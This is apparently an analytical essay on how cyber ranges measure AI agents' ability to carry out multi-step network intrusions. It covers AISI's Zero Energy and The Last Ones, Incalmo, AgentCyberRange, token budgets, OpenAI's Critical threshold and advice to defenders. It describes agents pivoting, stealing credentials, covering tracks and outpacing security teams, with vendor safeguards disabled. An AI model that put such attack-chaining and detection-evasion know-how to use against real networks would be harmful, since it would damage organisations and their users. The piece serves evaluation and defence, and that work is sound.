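The network was also small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, which AISI acknowledges is unusual now that most organisations rely on cloud services to manage logins. It had no real users. It also had none of the forgotten old systems found on most company networks, and their absence probably made it harder to attack than many real ones. The goal of recovering a hash was narrow. It showed that a model could take control of the research domain, but the model did not have to find or extract valuable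 files.

AISI had disabled the safeguards that OpenAI uses to stop its public models from helping with attacks. The results therefore show what the models can do without those safeguards, and ordinary customers should not expect the same help from the released versions.

AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Better scaffolds, larger budgets or a person guiding the agent might all improve the results, and the models carried out original security research that AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. The findings are a reasonable lower limit for the models' ability on Zero Energy as it stood, but a less convincing one for real networks, because the router, the missing patches and the lack of a security team all made the attack easier.

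### When open models might catch up

In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), deputy chief technology officer Peter Haigh cautioned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Help Net Security reports that he also expected open-weight models with hacking abilities comparable to the Astra models' to be available during 2027.

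Haigh based this forecast on a lag of four to six months, slightly shorter than the four to seven months AISI gave in the summer. GPT-6 Astra came out about five months after the April tests, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November. Using the longer lag hardly affects the forecast, because seven months after the later release is mid-June, which still leaves about half a year for delays.

The forecast's weak point is the lag between open and closed models, which AISI measured using open models that had caught up with closed ones from before April. Closed models have since improved unusually fast. If open-weight developers cannot match that pace, the lag will grow and 2027 may be too early. The forecast also depends on those developers continuing to release the weights of their best models.

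## What chained tasks show about an agent's planning

An agent in the five-machine network has to make each break-in work, which is the main thing a capture-the-flag puzzle tests. It also has to remember a password until it can use it, choose which machine to attack next and give up on machines that lead nowhere. A range tests these last three skills too, which together are roughly what people mean by an agent's planning.

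A range score combines all of this into one number. A low score on a long chain is by itself weak evidence of bad planning, because small failure rates at each step compound.

### The arithmetic of a long chain

Suppose an agent passes each step in a chain with probability p, independently of the other steps, and one failure ends the attempt. The chance of finishing a chain of n steps is then pⁿ. An agent with a 90 per cent chance of passing each step would finish a 32-step chain about 3 per cent of the time.

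The first version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 30 per cent of its attempts, which on these assumptions requires p to be about 96.3 per cent. The newer checkpoint finished it in 60 per cent, which requires p to be about 98.4 per cent. A gain of two percentage points on each step therefore doubles the completion rate, which is one reason scores on long ranges can jump so suddenly.

Under the same assumptions, the chance of completing at least k steps is pᵏ, so the average number of completed steps is p + p² + … + pⁿ = p(1 − pⁿ)/(1 − p). For 32 steps and a p of 96.3 per cent, this is about 18, compared with the average of 22 that AISI measured.

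The difference lies in the attempts that Mythos Preview did not finish. The formula predicts that these would end after about 12 steps on average, but they lasted about 18. With only seven such attempts, an average that high would occur by chance around 6 per cent of the time, so the figures alone don't rule out the simple model, though it has other problems.

Agents can retry failed steps. If a single try at a step works half the time and the agent can make five tries, it passes the step 96.9 per cent of the time. An agent that fails half its tries could therefore finish The Last Ones more than a third of the time, as long as it notices each failure and has budget left. This estimate is optimistic, because an agent that lacks the skill for a step will probably fail all five tries in much the same way.

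Another problem is that some steps are harder than others. If 31 steps in a chain were certain and step 19 worked 30 per cent of the time, the agent would again finish 30 per cent of its attempts, but every unfinished attempt would stop after step 18. The average would rise to 22.2 steps, almost exactly Mythos Preview's result. Many other combinations would fit just as well, so this doesn't show that step 19 was the obstacle. But the same completion rate and average can come from an agent that is slightly unreliable at every step or from one that often fails at a single step. Evaluators can distinguish the two by checking where the unfinished attempts end, because a single obstacle makes them cluster at one step.

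Cooling Tower provides stronger evidence that steps are not equally difficult. An agent with a 96.3 per cent chance of completing each step would finish all seven about 77 per cent of the time, but the first version of Mythos Preview never did. Steps also depend on one another. In the five-machine network, an agent that overlooks the document on the reception computer sees no consequence until two takeovers later, when it cannot open the backup server.

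### Incalmo and the missing middle layer

In April 2025, Hack The Box, a company that sells hacking exercises, held a contest in which AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy, one-step challenges and did about as well as 403 human teams. Humans did far better on the final multi-step challenges, according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025). These were presumably harder as well as longer, so the contest could not show whether difficulty or length caused the gap.

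Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) went further into the causes in *Incalmo*, a Carnegie Mellon University study. They built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 hosts. They designed ten by hand, based on earlier research and reports of real attacks, and generated the other 30 with a program. One network imitates the 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, in which attackers broke into web servers, found passwords there and used them to reach 48 databases. The agent's goal was to steal particular data or take full control of particular hosts.

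The agents had five 75-minute attempts at each network. The best existing system, which gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a command line and a prompt written with expert help, captured at least one target in only 3 of the 40 networks.

In logs from a smaller set of these networks, between 47 and 90 per cent of that system's actions, depending on the model and network, were irrelevant to the attack, such as guessing passwords for services that had no exploitable weakness. When the models chose a relevant task, they often carried it out incorrectly. Another system, PentestGPT, repeatedly suggested covering its tracks on the attacker's own computer. Irrelevant output also built up in the record of the attack, which the model had to reread. In one attempt, a single command added more than 30,000 characters of file names.

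Singer and colleagues responded by putting a layer of software, Incalmo, between the model and the network. The model chooses from five high-level instructions: scan a network, move to another host, gain greater privileges, search a host for information, or copy data out. Conventional programs turn each instruction into working commands. Incalmo also keeps a database of everything the attack has discovered, which the model can query, and provides a service that works out possible routes to a target.

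With this layer, Sonnet 4 captured at least one target in 37 of the 40 networks, and in 28 of them it did so in all five attempts. This measure is generous, since capturing one target in one attempt counts as success even in a network with dozens. Incalmo captured every target in only nine networks. Even so, the improvement is large, and it didn't depend much on the model. Anthropic reported that in an earlier round on ten networks, models using Incalmo fully compromised five and partly compromised four, but failed almost completely without it. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 3.5 did better than the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 when neither had Incalmo. But even small models with Incalmo outperformed larger ones without it.

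The follow-up experiments make it less clear that the models could already plan and only needed help with typing the right commands. Singer and colleagues replaced the five instructions with 19 smaller ready-made actions, such as reading a file, and tested ten models. The actions came from the same library that Incalmo uses, and the models could still query the database and the route-finder. None of them captured a target in any of ten networks. They apparently could not assemble small working actions into an attack, which is a planning failure of a sort. Restoring the five instructions but removing access to the database and route-finder was much less damaging, with the models succeeding in one to five fewer of the ten networks.

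Another experiment replaced the conventional programs with language models that wrote their own commands. The system failed on all three networks tried when all five programs were replaced, but succeeded on all three when only the lateral movement program was. This is roughly what we would expect from the chain arithmetic, because an attack is much more likely to succeed with one unreliable component than with five.

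The models were still unreliable at the planning left to them. In one attempt, Haiku 3.5 took over all 15 web servers twice, wasting 35 minutes on machines it already controlled. Some attempts ended after the first target, although the model could have used the route-finder to find more. The three networks where Incalmo failed all required scanning from outside and then again from inside. The models did not seem to grasp that the second scan could reveal different machines, which is the basic idea of pivoting. Sonnet 4, however, did recover from a dead end in the Equifax network. It took over a web server that gave no further access, switched to the other one and found the passwords there.

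These models are now old, and newer ones soon needed less help. In Anthropic's tests on the Equifax network, Sonnet 3.5 with ordinary security tools gave up before finding any targets, but with Incalmo it broke into a web server. Sonnet 4.5, with only the ordinary tools, immediately recognised the server's flaw from its own knowledge, exploited it, and copied out all of the simulated personal data. This was impressive progress in carrying out the steps, but the network is a poor test of a new model's planning because the Equifax breach is famous. Sonnet 4.5 may have learned the outline of the route, as well as the flaw, from its training data.

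### AgentCyberRange

By June 2026, researchers at Fudan University had a harder test of how well agents choose targets. Only 43 of the 156 internal hosts in *AgentCyberRange*'s eight ranges belong to an attack chain, and the rest are decoys or supporting machines. Each range has between 15 and 23 hosts in at least three subnets, and an agent has to pivot because only a few machines connect one subnet to the next. Some hosts restart periodically, so an agent loses access to them unless it has arranged a way back in.

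The benchmark's term for this part of an attack is post-exploitation, meaning everything after the attacker gets a foothold, although the agent must first break into an entry machine. An agent proves it has taken over a host by leaving a marker file there. The agent has up to 500 actions and two hours. The researchers ran six systems three times on each range at three levels of help. At the lowest level, the agent knew only the addresses of the entry machines. The middle level added a map of the network, and the highest added the specific weaknesses, sometimes including the location of leaked passwords.

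| Model and scaffold | No hints | Map | Map and weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 31.7% | 32.5% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 15.0% | 10.6% | 30.1% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max, Qwen Code | 13.0% | 13.0% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, Claude Code | 12.2% | 10.6% | 16.2% |
| GLM-5.1, Claude Code | 11.4% | 10.6% | 14.7% |
| Kimi 2.6, Kimi Code | 5.7% | 6.5% | 13.0% |

*Average share of post-exploitation tasks solved over three runs. The figures for Opus 4.7 exclude 12 attempts that ended when the model refused to continue.*

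Giving the agents a map of the network made almost no difference, because they could already find the machines well enough. They had trouble working out which ones mattered. Telling GPT-5.5 about the weaknesses raised its score by nearly 14 points, which is roughly how much it had lost by failing to find them itself. It still failed more than half of the tasks, so most of its shortfall came from breaking in, connecting the steps, or running out of time.

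Inconsistency explains some of the failures. With full hints, GPT-5.5 solved 68.3 per cent of the tasks at least once in three runs, but averaged 46.3 per cent per run. In one run without hints, it attacked a vulnerable service with a standard tool and failed. In another, it wrote its own attack on the same service and got in. The model was able to exploit the service, but its success depended on which approach it happened to choose.

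The researchers also read the failed attempts. The agents spent many actions on machines with no exploitable weakness, which an experienced tester would have set aside sooner. Their instructions had warned them not to spend equal effort on every entry machine. In every condition, the instructions also gave the agents the outline of a plan, which was to break in, pivot inward and repeat from each new host.

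The more revealing failure involved a company wiki. The intended route was to take over the wiki's server, recover its login details and read its pages, which contained a password for the company's code store. The code would then reveal a flaw in another application. Agents took over the server but missed the password because they didn't search the wiki properly. They treated the takeover as the goal. PentestGPT-V2, a newer agent built for this kind of work, failed in the same way, so its specialised scaffolding did not fix the problem.

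At its best, GPT-5.5 performed quite differently. In one range it gave up on several unproductive machines, broke into a reporting application and recovered an administrator's password from a database. It used that password in the next subnet, took full control of a second host and moved through it to a third subnet. There it compromised another machine but never found the credentials for the last one, a failure similar to the missed password in the wiki attack. The attempt still involved remembering what it had found, choosing targets and pivoting between machines over a long sequence.

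A separate part of the benchmark, on finding flaws in websites, shows that deeper flaws are harder to find. GPT-5.5 found 35 per cent of the flaws two interactions from the starting page and 11 per cent of those six away, roughly as if each extra interaction cut the share found by a quarter. Telling GPT-5.5 which pages were vulnerable doubled its average score from 16 to 32 per cent, and adding the type of flaw barely raised it further. Finding the right place was therefore a large part of the problem on websites, whereas inside the networks a map without the weaknesses was nearly useless.

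All of these scores predate the Astra models, so they are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes agents made in the first half of 2026 than of what the best agents can do now.

### Experiments inside Zero Energy

The successful runs on Zero Energy required a different kind of planning because the designers had left no trail of clues. Help Net Security quotes AISI's technical report as saying that the models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on knowledge of operating system internals, cryptography and how machines exchange messages, and combined what they had learned on different systems. According to Mathur, the models adapted to unfamiliar problems.

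The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI concluded the models "may possess greater autonomous problem-solving capabilities" than their predecessors. That wording seems right for the descriptions but a little too cautious for the results, since GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run. An agent that guesses how a service works, tests the guess and revises it has to notice its own failures, which the weaker agents in the earlier studies did badly.

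The number of steps wasn't fixed in advance, but suppose a successful attack needed 50. The model would have to get through each step 99.4 per cent of the time, counting retries, even if its true completion rate were 74 per cent, the bottom of its confidence interval.

These runs are weaker evidence of how well the models can find a route between machines, because the router fault let them skip the first pivot. Studying one hardened service until it can be exploited also requires deep technical knowledge, and an agent that excels at this could still choose badly among 20 ordinary machines. The failed runs of GPT-5.6 Sol would make a useful comparison. If Sol formed similar hypotheses but could not build the tools to test them, the advance would be mainly in technical skill. If it never formed them, or kept returning to ideas it had already disproved, improved planning would be the better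 explanation.

### Telling lack of skill from lack of planning

When an agent fails to finish a chain, it is nearly always unclear whether it lacked skill or planned poorly. AISI could not tell which caused GLM-5.2 to stall on The Last Ones.

AISI's narrower tasks offer a partial check because they test skills without requiring a long chain. DeepSeek V4-Pro scored about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on those tasks but fell below the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 also compared better with closed models on narrow tasks than on the range. Both results suggest that these open models are worse at sustaining an attack than their technical skill would imply. This evidence is fairly weak, because the narrow score averages many subjects and performance on the range may depend heavily on one subject that a model happens to be bad at.

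A lower success rate on whole attacks than on single tasks does not show that a model plans badly, because a whole attack can fail at any step. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 94 per cent of single network-attack tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved all of them, but they completed only 27 and 59 per cent of full scenarios, respectively. Both models also solved only about half of the tasks on avoiding detection. If a scenario had ten ordinary network steps and one step that required avoiding detection, each as hard as the average single task of its kind, multiplying the success rates would give about 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 52 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, close to what Irregular measured.

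Irregular's real scenarios are surely more varied than the imagined one, but the imagined one reproduces most of the gap without any planning failure. A low score on a chain is evidence of poor planning only if it is lower than the agent's success on the individual steps would predict. To know that, an evaluator has to measure the agent's success on those steps at the difficulty they have in the chain.

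A more direct comparison would start from the point where an agent stalled. The evaluator could copy the range in that state and give the same model a fresh start with an expert's notes on everything discovered so far. If it then gets through, it had the skill and was held back by its memory or its choices. If it still fails after the evaluator tells it which machine to attack and what the weakness is, it probably lacks the skill. The notes need to come first, because naming the weakness at the outset would spare the agent much of the planning and hide whether planning or skill was the problem. The hint levels in AgentCyberRange come closest to this test, although they apply from the start of an attempt and reveal several things at once.

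Extra budget can also help to separate the explanations. An agent that keeps advancing when it has more tokens was probably slow or wasteful, while one that stays at the same step is more likely to lack something it needs. Mythos Preview was still gaining steps on The Last Ones when it reached its limit. GLM-5.2's stall looks more like a real obstacle, but an agent repeating itself because of a bad summary would stall in the same way.

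Only the transcript can show whether the agent ever found the password it needed and whether each summary kept it. People cannot closely read more than a few transcripts of runs that last many hours, so evaluators increasingly use software to find the relevant passages. Transect, an open-source tool announced on AISI's *Blog* in October 2026, helps them follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against what the agent did.

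## The case for treating ranges as realistic proxies

Supporters of treating ranges as realistic proxies argue that an agent in a range does the same kind of work as a real intruder, and that many real networks are no harder to attack. They also argue that the tests limit agents in ways that a determined attacker would avoid. Infosecurity Magazine notes that AISI did not design Zero Energy as a perfect simulation of a live company network, but these arguments don't depend on it being one. If supporters are right, an agent completing a range is a warning about real networks, and there is little reassurance in an agent failing to complete one.

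### Why puzzles are no longer enough

Even expert-level CTFs test skills in isolation, as AISI pointed out in April, while a real attack chains dozens of steps across several hosts and can take human experts weeks. A CTF could reproduce any single step the intruder took at Capita, but the damage came from taking those steps in sequence over nine days.

Ben Dewar-Powell, AISI's chief information security officer, described the worry as "the automation of the entire kill chain" in The Independent's *AI will ‘pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’*. Campaigns that had taken weeks could then take hours and run in parallel, which would change the economics of attacking. Testing skills separately cannot show how close AI agents are to automating a whole attack.

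Irregular adds that models commonly do well on single tasks but fail when they have to combine tasks in the right order or recover from their own errors. It concludes that testing only single tasks underestimates the risk, but this seems backwards, because such tests make a model that can do the steps but not the full chain look more dangerous than it is. The observation is still a good reason to test full attack chains.

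By the spring of 2026, AISI was also running out of narrow tasks hard enough to test models. To measure progress on these tasks, AISI estimates how long each would take a human expert and fits a curve to a model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve drops to 80 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and the figure stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. AISI calculated a similar doubling time for software tasks, 4.2 months, using data from METR, a research non-profit. In May, AISI reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had risen well above the trend.

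Nobody knows how far above that figure the horizon is, because only six of AISI's tasks take eight hours or more and none takes over 12. GPT-5.5 solved five of those six every time, and solved the sixth once AISI lifted its cap on tokens. Without the cap, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon, because the curve of success against task length never fell to 80 per cent. The task lengths are also uncertain, because AISI timed human experts on a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

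All this is a good argument for replacing the puzzles with something harder, but a weaker argument that the replacement is realistic, because a test can be long and difficult without resembling an intrusion. The resemblance depends on whether the designers chose obstacles that an attacker would meet in a company's network.

### How secure the real targets are

Peter Haigh of the NCSC thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks. According to Help Net Security, he also considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly encounters. CircleID's *UK Unveils AI Cyber Shield to Counter Machine-Speed Digital Threats* reports a similar view from other British officials, who argue that many successful attacks still exploit basic failings, such as outdated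 software.

An attacker who can choose among many companies can succeed even if the typical one is well defended. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose an attempt on a company costs $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, and one attempt in 100 succeeds. The attacker would spend $16,800 on the model for each company compromised, which a criminal group could probably afford. So even if Zero Energy were easier than 99 out of 100 real networks, an agent's success on it would still matter.

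This calculation leaves out the work of getting initial access to 100 companies, which the range did not test. It also assumes that the attacker loses only money when an attempt fails.

Haigh's comparison has a weakness, because a network's security depends on monitoring as well as configuration. Zero Energy was better configured than many real networks, but nobody was monitoring it. A company with flawed software and a competent security team might be a harder target. The NCSC also helps organisations that have been attacked, so it may see a disproportionate number of poorly secured networks. These points don't refute Haigh's claim about "some share" of networks, but they make it hard to say how large that share is.

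### Agreement between developers and tests

As more developers' models improve on the same range, it gets harder to believe that a high score only shows that a company trained its model on something very similar. The Chinese model Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, after Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had done so. NIST, the American standards agency whose AI centre ran the assessment with AISI, reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

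FrontierCyber provides better evidence, although it isn't a range. In it, Irregular tests models against real software and hardware with no planted flaws, and some challenges require a model to discover a new vulnerability.

| FrontierCyber challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra beat its predecessor here as it did on Zero Energy, so the range seems to have picked up a real difference in ability. As on CyScenarioBench, though, the improvement was much smaller than on Zero Energy, and neither model solved anything in the top category. (The labels are a rough guide to difficulty, since both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones.)

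A range could therefore rank models correctly and still overstate what all of them can do. FrontierCyber also can't establish how well the models would do inside a company, because breaking one well-made product is a different task from moving through a network.

### What a token cap hides

Evaluators limit tokens to keep their tests affordable and comparable. Until late 2025 this rarely affected the results, because most models got stuck early and wasted any extra budget. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March, AISI and Irregular ran older and newer models on their private hacking tasks, with limits of 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. The newer models made productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

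Attackers without government funding could afford these budgets. A run with the 50-million-token limit cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60.

Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million, enough to change a judgement about how dangerous it is. At that rate, another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

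Token caps understate agents' abilities most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July, reports the fewest tokens any agent used to solve each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks. That minimum rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested completed it on a budget of less than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every attempt at 2.5 million tokens would have seen only failures, even from models that could finish with a larger budget.

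### Why a cap also changes the trend

A token cap can make progress look slower as well as lowering each score. Thirty million tokens for 20 hours of expert work is 1.5 million tokens an hour. Suppose that every task needs tokens at this rate, and that three successive models can handle tasks that take an expert one, four and 16 hours when there is no cap.

| Model | Horizon without a cap | Horizon with 2.5 million tokens | Horizon with 50 million tokens |
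|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Second | 4 hours | 1 hour 40 minutes | 4 hours |
| Third | 16 hours | 1 hour 40 minutes | 16 hours |

With the smaller budget, progress seems to stop at the second model, even though the third can handle tasks four times as long. The larger budget would cover more than 33 hours of work, so it shows the full improvement.

AISI found a milder version of this effect. For models released over the previous year, the trend in horizons was about 60 per cent steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A change of that size would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9. The larger budget raised one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about four hours, and the frontier horizon from roughly two hours to 14. The real effect is smaller than the one in the table partly because newer models also need fewer tokens for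 the same task, as McFadyen and colleagues found on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks.

The frontier figures are shaky. The fourteen-hour figure is longer than any task in the suite AISI described in May, so it was presumably extrapolated from the fitted curve. The two-hour figure looks low, given that Mythos Preview had solved every task of eight hours or more under the same cap. The evidence that a cap hides progress is much stronger than the evidence for how much it hides.

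More tokens do not help every model. On The Last Ones, McFadyen and colleagues found that three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens, but Sonnet 4.5 and the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 had apparently reached the limit of its ability, while the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint was already completing most of the steps. AISI had expected the first version of Mythos Preview to improve beyond 100 million tokens, so within weeks the strongest model had gone from needing a larger budget to having enough. METR (2026) sensibly suggests that a plain score is fine if extra spending hardly changes it, but that the measure has to account for spending if more of it still brings high returns.

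The argument from token budgets assumes that an agent can keep trying. AISI suspects that extra computing helps most where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes, as they can in hacking and programming. In an unwatched range, an agent can try one attack after another for hours. On a watched network, each failed attack might alert somebody before the agent has used its whole budget. A large budget is the right test of an intruder whom nobody interrupts, but a small one may happen to give a better estimate for an intruder who will be caught after an hour.

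### Scaffolds, human help and newer versions

AISI says its simple scaffold also lowers its scores. McFadyen and colleagues chose simple, general methods so that their results would be a lower bound. The Incalmo experiments showed that better software could help older models a great deal. However, Anthropic notes that the researchers built some of Incalmo's tools for the study's own scenarios, and that an attacker would have to add new ones to threaten real networks. Some of the gain from a better scaffold may therefore not carry over from the range to real networks.

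A person working with the agent could also help, for instance by noticing that it was wasting hours on a machine that led nowhere. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. Published scores also go out of date quickly, since the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had overtaken the first one by May.

These are good reasons to treat a model's score as a minimum if it sometimes fails a range. They matter less for the Astra models on Zero Energy. Both succeeded in every completed run, so a bigger budget or a human partner could have made them faster or cheaper but could not have raised their success rate. When AISI calls those results a floor, it must mean that the models could also break into harder networks. Whether they could depends on what makes those networks harder. A better scaffold might well help against stronger encryption, but it is less obvious that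 it would help against an alert security team. In a passage quoted by Mathur, AISI lists getting initial access and having to "avoid or outpace" such a team among the remaining barriers.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI has a policy, the Preparedness Framework, for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. Its highest level for hacking ability is Critical, and a model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

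- Without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them.
- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability for Astra, which it later released as GPT-6 Astra. It paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security rules. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was Critical, its first model to get that label, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, and planned to give only a small group of testers access to its advanced hacking abilities at first.

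OpenAI named no cyber range in either announcement, and its evidence was mostly about exploits. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second version from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version too, and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. In tests led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control of a hardened operating system.

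These results bear mainly on the first condition. Zero Energy, which AISI published three months later, comes much closer to the second, because the models faced a hardened network with a goal but no hints. cursdeguvernare.ro reports that their behaviour there supports OpenAI's assessment of both Astra models. That seems fair given the wording of the second condition, which doesn't require real-world systems as the first does. Neither condition requires anyone to be defending the target. But OpenAI wrote the threshold to prevent severe harm outside the laboratory, so it matters a great deal whether the hardened target resembles a real one.

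A company deciding whether to restrict a model may reasonably act on range results before it knows how well they predict real attacks. Restricting the model unnecessarily would delay a release and inconvenience some customers, but ignoring accurate results could lead to a wave of break-ins.

### Advice to organisations

Official advice has followed the range results closely. In April, after Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI urged organisations to attend to basics such as security updates, access controls and logging. In December, after Zero Energy, Haigh told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He advised them to take systems off the internet where possible, fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, replace old systems they cannot patch, protect administrator accounts and watch continuously for intruders. He acknowledged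 that only the urgency of this advice was new.

Most of these measures also work against human intruders, so organisations would lose little by following them even if the ranges turned out to be poor imitations of real networks. But the range results do not support every measure equally. The models in Zero Energy started with a connection to the network, so their success does not show how easily they could have got in from the internet, and the advice to reduce internet exposure needs other support.

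The advice on detection and response follows much more directly. Zero Energy had strong controls but no defenders to stop an attack, and the Astra models got through. Haigh expects that defenders could detect such attacks, but he warns, according to Diario TI, that detection helps only if they react in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, while Capita took 58 hours to isolate one computer.

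## The case against: what simulated networks leave out

Critics of cyber ranges accept that agents complete them, but object that a range covers only part of an attack, in a network much simpler than most real ones. AISI partly agrees. When it reported the first completion of The Last Ones in April, it wrote that the differences between its ranges and real networks made the ranges "easier targets". The most obvious difference, the lack of defenders, certainly makes them easier. But some other gaps make a range harder than a real network, and Zero Energy closed a few of them.

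| What a range usually lacks | Effect on the agent's task | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| The need to get in first | Easier | AISI planned a version of this, but the router fault let models skip it |
| Doubt about whether any route exists | Easier | Largely closed, with no planted path |
| Strong security controls | Easier | Mostly closed |
| Thousands of machines to search | Easier | Still open |
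| Old systems and years of mistakes | Harder | Still open |
| Users and cloud login services | Could go either way | Still open |
| The need to choose a goal and recognise success | Easier | Still open |
| Choosing victims, preparing infrastructure, staying hidden for weeks, making money | Easier | Still open |

### Starting inside the network

AISI started Mythos Preview inside the network and told it to attack. A real attacker has to get in first, so a range score measures only the chance of reaching the goal once inside. If an agent gets into one company in 20 and then reaches its goal 60 per cent of the time, it succeeds against 3 per cent of the companies it tries.

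Getting in may not be the main obstacle, however. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC's Early Warning service told 8,500 organisations that they might have been compromised, while 337 attacks needed the NCSC's help, 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. These figures count different things, and many of the warnings may have been false alarms, but they suggest that footholds are far more common than serious attacks. If so, much of the difficulty comes after the foothold, which is the part that a range does test. An attacker can also break in manually, or buy access from another criminal, and then use an agent for the rest.

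The starting machine also differs from a real foothold. The agent gets a computer full of hacking tools, whereas the intruder at Capita began on an employee's computer whose security software raised an alert within eight minutes. But that computer had a working account and saved passwords, while agents in The Last Ones and Zero Energy started with no credentials.

### A route that must exist

When designers plant a path through a simulated network, they guarantee that a persistent agent can succeed. Suppose that ten machines might offer the next step, and an agent has thoroughly checked nine of them and found nothing. If the designers put a route through exactly one of the ten, it must be the last one, and the agent should use the rest of its budget there. If there was instead only an even chance that one of the ten offered a route, and each was equally likely to be the one, then each machine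 started with a 5 per cent chance. After nine failures, the chance for the tenth is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 9 per cent, and an intruder might sensibly give up and attack another company.

The guarantee that the network can be broken into also limits what a success rate means. Mythos Preview completed three of its ten attempts in April on a network with that guarantee. To apply that rate to real companies, we would have to multiply it by the share of them that have a usable route, which nobody knows.

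Zero Energy had no planted route, so it is good evidence against the suspicion that agents can only follow a trail left by a designer. It doesn't show how many other hardened networks have a route. The models also had some reason to expect that the task was possible, since somebody had set it. And "hardened" can describe very different levels of security. When Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on a range of real targets, it found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened ones.

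A planted path can also make a test harder. If a range has only one route, an agent that cannot complete one of its steps can get no further, whereas an intruder in a neglected company network may find another route.

### Small and tidy networks

The Last Ones, a simulated network, has about 20 hosts, while the attacker in the Capita breach triggered a password reset on 59,359 accounts. Network size affects an intruder in two opposite ways, which are easiest to see with invented numbers.

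Suppose that one machine in 100 has a mistake serious enough to let an intruder in. A company with 1,000 machines will have about ten such mistakes, and almost certainly at least one. An intruder checking machines in random order would need to check about 91 of them to find the first. A network of 20 machines would have no such mistake about 82 per cent of the time, so designers plant one, which takes 10 or 11 checks to find on average. The larger network is more likely to have a way in than a small network with nothing planted, but finding it takes about nine times as much searching as finding the planted mistake. The extra searching takes only time and tokens if nobody is watching the network, but otherwise each check also adds to the risk of getting caught.

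Searching also fills the agent's record with text, which was already a problem in the Incalmo study's networks of at most 50 hosts.

Real networks have also had years to accumulate mistakes. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, blames "years of technical debt" for the gaps that AI has exposed, ITPro reports. In the energy sector, for example, many old systems were never meant to connect to the internet. Sam Thornton of the security company Bridewell is frustrated that people still have to discuss default passwords and poorly secured remote access. The NCSC expects that by 2028 attackers will probably be using AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. An agent exploiting known flaws would need much less original research than Zero Energy required.

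In a range without users, an agent can't exploit a user's reused password or fool anyone with a fraudulent message, but it also doesn't risk a user noticing that a computer is behaving oddly.

The effect of leaving out cloud login services is harder to guess. The provider maintains and monitors the service, so an intruder cannot control every account by taking over a server in the victim's building. But one stolen cloud account may give an intruder access to a person's email, files and applications from anywhere, without moving between machines. An agent's success against an ordinary Active Directory network is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform against a company that runs mostly in the cloud.

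### Knowing what to look for

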